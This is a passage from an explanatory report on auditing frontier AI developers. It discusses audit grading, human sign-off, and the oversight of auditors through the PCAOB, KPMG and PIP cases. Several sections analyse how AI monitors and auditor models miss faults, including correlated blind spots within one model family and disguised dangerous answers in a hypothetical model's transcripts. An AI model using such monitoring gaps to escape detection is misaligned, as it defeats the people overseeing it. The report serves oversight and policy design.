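| In-house team, different models, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% | 55.8% |
| Proposed minimum for high-risk systems | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% | 56.9% |
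| External firm, different models, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% | 83.7% |
| Regulator's auditor, different models, attested records | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 85.9% | 93.0% |

The external firm that uses the auditee's model family reports 90 per cent of the faults it catches but catches only 9.9 per cent of the hardest ones, so in the worst case it reports 8.9 per cent of faults (0.9 × 9.9). The in-house team that uses different models reports only 60 per cent of what it catches but catches 85.9 per cent, so it reports 51.6 per cent. On these figures, a company would gain more from giving its in-house team a different model family than from hiring an outside firm that uses the company's own.

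These percentages are based on assumptions, not measurements. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the reporting rates and assumed that 90 per cent of the misses by an auditor from the same family would have the same cause as the auditee's. For the highest technology grade they assumed only 5 per cent, the top of the range that an industrial safety standard expects for diverse electronic systems. If different companies' models are only as independent as Kohli's panel suggests, the in-house team's worst case falls from 51.6 to 30.6 per cent, which is still better than 8.9 per cent.

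The reporting rates may be too high. Auditors hired by factories in Gujarat reported at most about one in eight of the plants that broke the particulate limit, although skipped sampling explains some of that. If the in-house team in the table reported fewer than one in ten of the faults it caught, it would do worse than the external firm. The case for changing the technology first therefore depends on employees being willing to report bad news about their own company.

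The calculation also leaves out any faults that human auditors find themselves. An external firm whose staff read some of the transcripts could do much better than 8.9 per cent. The calculation leaves out false alarms too, so an AI auditor that flagged every invoice would appear perfect.

### Where the lowest grade misleads

The table contains a counterexample to the lowest-grade rule. The in-house team with different models has an overall grade of 1, but its worst case is better than that of the grade 2 arrangement proposed as the minimum for high-risk systems. A hospital group that insisted on grade 2 would reject the in-house audit and might accept one that, by the authors' figures, finds less.

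The rule can also hide an improvement. Suppose an audit starts with a grade of 1 on all three scales. Raising only control or only technology to 3 adds nothing to the worst case, because two of the four faults leave no reliable trace in ordinary logs. Raising only evidence to 3 adds 17.4 percentage points, but the overall grade is still 1, as it is with the other two changes.

Ghanem and Al-Bander checked all 64 possible combinations of grades. Among pairs of audits with different overall grades, the higher-graded audit had the better worst case in 70.5 per cent. The worst cases were equal in 24.2 per cent, nearly always at zero, and the higher-graded audit's was worse in 5.4 per cent.

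Ghanem and Al-Bander also compared taking the lowest of the three grades with other ways of combining them. Averaging the grades gave an audit more credit than it deserved in 92.2 per cent of combinations, whereas taking the lowest did so in 26.6 per cent. Multiplying them did so in 15.6 per cent, but gave too little credit more often. They keep the lowest grade partly because it is easy to read and identifies the weakest part of the audit.

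These comparisons test the rule only against the authors' own assumptions. For a real test, the authors propose planting faults in AI agents and having auditors with each technology grade look for them. This could also show whether a 2 for evidence is comparable to a 2 for control, which nobody has established.

For now, the rule is most useful for flagging combinations that contain a zero. Those had an average worst case of 1.3 per cent, compared with 30.7 per cent for the rest. Above zero, the overall grade discards too much information, since audits with an overall grade of 1 range from 0 to 51.6 per cent. Ghanem and Al-Bander would require every report to publish all three grades, and a buyer should read those before the overall grade.

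### A person issues the opinion

Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's proposal, AI systems may suggest lines of inquiry and gather evidence, but a named person must issue the audit opinion and have the authority to withhold it. British financial auditors already work under a similar principle. According to *AI related risks in audit*, an article from ACCA, an accountants' professional body, the audit firm and the partner in charge remain fully responsible for the quality of an audit whatever AI tools they use.

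A human signature adds little if the signer simply approves what the software produced. The FRC, Britain's audit regulator, wrote *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) for audit firms. It lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, among the risks when people supervise AI tools.

The FRC also recommends having one model review another's work, and considers a review by the same model meaningful if it gets different instructions. This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding that models gained least from checking their own answers. New instructions might help Heron catch a page missing from its summary of Northfield's records, but they wouldn't help it recognize the brewery disguise if it lacked the knowledge to do so.

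The lead auditor therefore needs to read some of the transcripts that the software passed. Suppose the software marks 5,800 of the 6,000 as harmless, but 1 per cent of those are dangerous. If the lead auditor reads 300 of the 5,800 at random, the chance of finding at least one dangerous answer is about 95 per cent. A busy lead auditor might read only the 200 that the software flagged, and would then miss every dangerous answer among the rest.

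Ghanem and Al-Bander give their highest technology grade to a check that a person repeats, because a person shares no software with Heron. But people and models can find the same faults hard to spot. A lead auditor who knows no chemistry might also mistake the brewery conversation for harmless advice, so a chemist should read that part of the sample.

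## Who checks the auditors

Heron's lead auditor can check the software by rereading a random sample of the transcripts it passed. Somebody else can likewise check the lead auditor by reading a sample of the audit firm's work. American accounting has had a body for this since 2002, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), but frontier AI has no equivalent.

| Tool | What the overseer does | Where it tends to fail |
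|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Confirms that a firm has qualified staff and sound procedures | A competent firm can still do careless work |
| Licensing | Decides who may do the work at all | Strict rules keep firms out |
| Inspection of working papers | Reads the notes, test records and drafts behind a signed opinion | The firm may tidy the file first |
| Repeat audit | Sends a second team to redo some of the tests | It costs a lot, and both teams may make the same mistake |
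| Sanctions | Fines, suspends or strikes off a firm or a person | The overseer may need the firm too much to punish it |
| Liability | Lets people harmed by a bad audit sue | Cases take years, and a small firm can't pay |
| Public track record | Publishes each firm's faults and failed opinions | Serious failures may be too rare to rank firms |

An inspector reading the working papers on Heron might find that the tester scored only 4,000 of the 6,000 transcripts. But if the tester scored all 6,000 badly, the papers could look perfect, and only a repeat audit like the Gujarat re-checks would reveal the bad scoring.

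An overseer can deter skimped audits by rechecking only some of them, provided the penalty is large enough. Suppose an audit firm could save $200,000 by skipping half its tests. If inspectors examine one audit in five and notice skimped work 60 per cent of the time, they catch the firm with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Skimping becomes unprofitable once the penalty exceeds $200,000 / 0.12, or about $1.7 million. A small firm may not have that much, so the only threat large enough to deter it may be the loss of its licence, and with it years of future fees.

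### The regress problem

If Heron's auditor needs an inspector, the inspector presumably needs one too. The PCAOB answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The SEC answers to Congress, and Congress answers to voters, who don't see the audit files. Philosophers call this a regress, because each answer raises the same question again.

The main difficulty with adding levels of checkers is that nobody checks the top level, and a fault there can spread downwards. Inspectors who know that their board dislikes bad news may write milder findings, and auditors will learn from those findings how much they can get away with. Cost is a smaller problem. If each level rechecks a fifth of the work of the level below, even an endless series of levels would add only a quarter to the cost of the audit (0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + ... = 0.25).

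The usual reply is that an insurer, a rival audit firm, a journalist, a worried employee and a court can all check the same audit, and several of them can check each other, so none has to be the final checker. The insurer loses money if Heron's safeguards are weak, while the rival may win a client by exposing sloppy work, so Northfield can't win both over with the same favour.

Having several parties check the auditors works if those parties have different incentives and can see enough of the evidence. It fails if one political change alters all their incentives at once, or if each party assumes that another has already checked.

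### The accounting board and its inspection results

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts in accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect accounting firms, which until then had mostly reviewed one another. The PCAOB inspects firms with at least 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. By law it must publish a report on each inspection, although parts of the report stay confidential.

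Its best-known measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor signed without enough evidence to support the opinion. The PCAOB (2026) cautions that such a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
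|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These "Big Four" combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, puts the odds that chance alone produced the Big Four's latest improvement at 1 in 14,000 and suggests that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. The PCAOB dated all four firms' reports the same day in 2025, but spread them over nine weeks in 2026, with EY's last. A firm may challenge draft findings before the board and then ask the SEC to review them, so the delay could mean that findings were removed. The law keeps that process secret, and the post acknowledges that it is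 speculating.

The odds show that something changed, but the cause is unclear. Inspectors choose most audits by risk, so a change in how they choose could also have lowered the rate. The post measures its trend from 2022, when the Big Four's rate had already risen to 26 per cent. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives a rate of 12 per cent for 2020, which makes 8 per cent less extraordinary. Elsewhere, inspectors still found faults in 66 per cent of the audits of brokerage firms they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The difference could reflect real improvement at the biggest firms, or leniency towards them because of their influence.

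Outsiders have good reason to ask who checks the auditors, because the position of the PCAOB, the US board that oversees auditors of public companies, has weakened. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, the SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the board was planning to close the office that represents investors. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* describes a proposal to drop a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls.

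The PCAOB is still active. In November it created five specialist enforcement units (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). It also approved a strategy to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

According to a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, two groups could find out what happened to the inspection findings. The directors who oversee a company's audit can ask its auditor for the draft reports, which the audit firm is free to share. Congress can demand answers under oath. Such overlapping checks are supposed to make a final authority unnecessary, though the post concedes that Congress has overseen the board only weakly for years.

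### How KPMG obtained the inspection lists

In the PCAOB's 2013 inspections, 23 of 50 KPMG audits were deficient. KPMG set out to improve its results and hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected the firm. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), whose facts KPMG admitted, Sweet copied confidential files before leaving the PCAOB, including the list of KPMG audits it planned to inspect in 2015. A second inspector, Cynthia Holder, soon followed Sweet to KPMG. In March 2016 a third inspector, Jeffrey Wada, who was angry at missing a promotion, read Holder the names of 13 clients over the phone.

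KPMG had already signed those clients' audit reports, but under professional standards it had 45 days to assemble the final files. Senior staff used that time to review the working papers for seven banks on the list and suggest revisions. They hid the reason by telling colleagues that they were doing routine work on 35 banks.

KPMG had often drawn criticism for how it audited banks' allowances for bad loans. In 2016 it drew none, and the PCAOB said that two of the bank audits Sweet had reviewed were examples of high quality. After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks as replacements and found faults in the loan-allowance work in six of them. The comparison is imperfect because the banks were different, but it is strong evidence that advance warning had made the original inspections nearly worthless.

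The PCAOB learned of the scheme only when KPMG reported it. In 2017 Wada passed on a list of 47 planned inspections, and Sweet warned a KPMG partner that her audit was on it. The partner, who had no official oversight role, became suspicious, and her concerns reached the firm's management, which led to the report.

KPMG paid a $50 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The SEC also found that KPMG's auditors had shared answers to training exams, and that some had lowered the pass mark so far that they could pass with less than a quarter of the answers correct. Some of the exams were for training that the SEC had ordered as a sanction for an earlier bad audit.

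The criminal cases later failed. In 2022 an appeal court held in another case that a regulator's confidential plans were not "property" under the fraud law. King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023) explains that prosecutors then conceded they hadn't shown the inspection lists were property either. Holder had served eight months in prison before a judge threw out her convictions, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). A law on AI auditing could avoid this gap by making it an offence to leak or use an inspection plan.

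Some other remedies are simple. KPMG now locks its files within two business days of signing. An audit firm could also give outsiders a hash of the file when it locks the file, so that they could detect later edits. Cooling-off periods would have to cover inspectors as well as auditors.

### What the breast-implant certifier had to check

In Europe, a manufacturer of high-risk medical devices needs a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private firm that a government has designated. Under the rules then in force, the manufacturer could choose the firm. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which first approved its quality system in 1997. From late 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with an unapproved silicone gel. It kept its certificates until France's health agency inspected the factory in March 2010 and found the unapproved gel.

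The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) concerned a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP, all announced in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. The court held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine business records or test devices. But if there is evidence that a device may not comply, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to find out. The court also held that certification exists to protect patients, but left each country to decide when patients can claim compensation from a certifier.

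The French courts therefore had to decide whether TÜV Rheinland had seen any warning signs. Its auditors said they had checked PIP's purchasing department. In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, upheld a finding that the department's records contained an obvious anomaly. In 2004, PIP bought none of the approved gel but made about 20,000 implants. It had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from the database but hadn't recorded fake purchases of the approved gel. An auditor who compared gel purchases with implant production could have caught the fraud. The court also accepted that an unannounced visit would have exposed it, because staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming.

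A second ruling that day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), describes how auditors from TÜV Rheinland's French subcontractor played down the faults they found, recommended keeping the certificate and grew steadily closer to the manufacturer. This resembles the slow capture of Heron's auditors described earlier, and it happened even though the subcontractor worked for an officially designated certifier.

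TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) defends the firm by saying that its role was to verify procedures, not to test finished products, and that the criminal courts found it to be a victim of PIP's fraud. Both points are true, but an auditor whose check of procedures includes the purchasing records should notice a year without purchases.

Compensation has been slow. In 2021 an appeal court admitted claims from 13,456 women and rejected 6,205 whose documents didn't prove that they had the certified model, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). In 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland was at fault, but sent the question of damages back to another court because the judges had made the firm pay for implants sold before the fraud began.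 Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports awards averaging €16,555 each to a separate group of 13 women. French courts ruled again in 2024 that the certifier could be liable, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac's *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025).

The most useful part of this history for AI is the duty to follow up warning signs. Suppose Northfield's safety reports describe 500 tests on each of 12 model versions, but its computing bills for those months show almost no testing. An auditor who has both documents and doesn't compare them has made the same mistake as TÜV Rheinland. A rule could require auditors to investigate such a mismatch without making them examine every bill in every audit.

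### An oversight board for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Until it exists, they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for published studies of how good the audits are. Money from AI companies would recreate the payment problem for the people checking the auditors, unless someone else controlled how it was spent.

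A board overseeing AI auditors would do better to examine each audit in depth and test the firms on models with planted faults, because it couldn't rely on deficiency rates. The PCAOB inspected 64 audits at each of the Big Four in 2025, enough to show that the fall in EY's deficiency rate from 28 to 5 per cent was not due to chance. If an AI board could inspect only six audits a year, a fall from two deficient audits to none would be very weak evidence of improvement.

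An AI board would also need auditors' working papers to inspect. The Illinois Act doesn't require auditors to keep them, so an inspector who arrived a year later might find only the report. The PCAOB's recent troubles are a reason not to let one agency appoint the board's members, set its budget and review its findings. If the board had to publish how many findings it dropped between the draft and the final report, outsiders wouldn't have to guess from the dates.

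### Certifying the certifiers: ISO/IEC 42006

Bodies that certify AI management systems already have rules to follow. These systems are the policies and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for them. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to the general standard for certification bodies, covering matters such as auditors' knowledge of AI and how long an audit should take. National accreditation bodies can assess certifiers against ISO/IEC 42006, and they also evaluate one another, so the chain of checks ends in mutual review.

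It should help to keep out certifiers who know nothing about AI. But the certificate covers a management system, not a model, which is close to how TÜV Rheinland described its own role. Northfield could follow its release approval procedures perfectly and still release a Heron that explains how to make a weapon, so someone would have to test the model as well.

### Competing licensed assessors

The FRONTIER Act would license several private assessors and let the largest developers choose among them. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill. He traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. King expects assessors to build track records, because no developer wants an assessor that is known to be slow or incompetent,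 or that charges more. The government would revoke an assessor's licence for biased or shoddy work.

Most of the incentives King lists push assessors to give customers what they want. Northfield would prefer a fast, cheap assessor, and it might also prefer a lenient one. PIP could choose its notified body too. Competition improves audits only if an assessor loses more from leniency than it gains, and that depends almost entirely on the threat of losing its licence.

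Fathom, which promotes this model, wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes. That works for common failures, but catastrophes are too rare to rank verifiers by. Suppose a lenient verifier has three clients, each with a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe in any year. The first catastrophe would take about 17 years on average, compared with about 33 for a strict verifier whose clients were half as risky. Either verifier could easily have one early by chance. The government would have to judge verifiers on near misses, repeat audits and planted faults instead. Fathom also wants the bill to give the government more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

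### Whether auditors need immunity

The bill would protect licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct. Supporters argue that few firms would otherwise take the work. If all 13,456 women in the French case received the average award that Reuters reports, the total would be about €223 million. An AI audit firm with 30 employees couldn't pay anything close to that, and an AI catastrophe could cost far more.

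The argument against immunity is that an auditor who can't be sued has less reason to be careful. The wilful misconduct test would probably also protect an assessor who failed to compare two records, as TÜV Rheinland's auditors did. And victims may have nobody else to sue. PIP went into liquidation two weeks after the inspection that exposed it.

The threat of a lawsuit gives an auditor more reason to be careful when the auditor has more to lose. Suppose skipping a check adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm is $1 million, but a firm worth $5 million can lose only $5 million, so its own expected loss is $500. Granting such a firm immunity therefore removes very little deterrence. A large firm has far more to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit is more likely to make it careful, but also more likely to make it refuse the job.

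Penalizing careless work whether or not a disaster follows avoids most of this dilemma. In the earlier example, inspectors caught skimped work 12 per cent of the time, making detection 1,200 times as likely as the disaster here. The case for immunity is therefore reasonable only if regular inspection comes with it. If immunity depended on good practice, as Brundage and colleagues propose, an auditor who ignored an obvious warning sign would lose it. The developer should also have to carry enough insurance to pay victims who can't sue the auditor.

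### Whether a regulator could afford to revoke a licence

The SEC could legally have barred KPMG from auditing public companies, but fined it instead. The SEC didn't say in its order that KPMG was too important to lose, but the Big Four audit companies worth about 80 per cent of the American stock market. There were five such firms until 2002, when Arthur Andersen collapsed after a criminal conviction over Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. Regulators who remember this will hesitate to remove another large audit firm.

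AI auditing would start with even fewer firms. If four firms each audited three developers and one lost its licence, each remaining firm would take on one more client. If two firms each audited six, the remaining firm would have to double its work at once, probably by hiring the other firm's staff. Both firms would know this, so the threat of losing a licence wouldn't deter them much.

The threat of a smaller penalty is more believable. A regulator could ban a firm from taking new clients for a year, make it pay for another firm to repeat the faulty audit, or withdraw one lead auditor's personal accreditation and let the rest of the team continue under supervision. The government could also keep some auditing capacity of its own. King wants Congress to invest heavily in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, as a source of shared methods rather than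 a regulator. If the Center's staff could also take over an audit for a few months, the government could strike off a bad firm without leaving a developer like Northfield unexamined.
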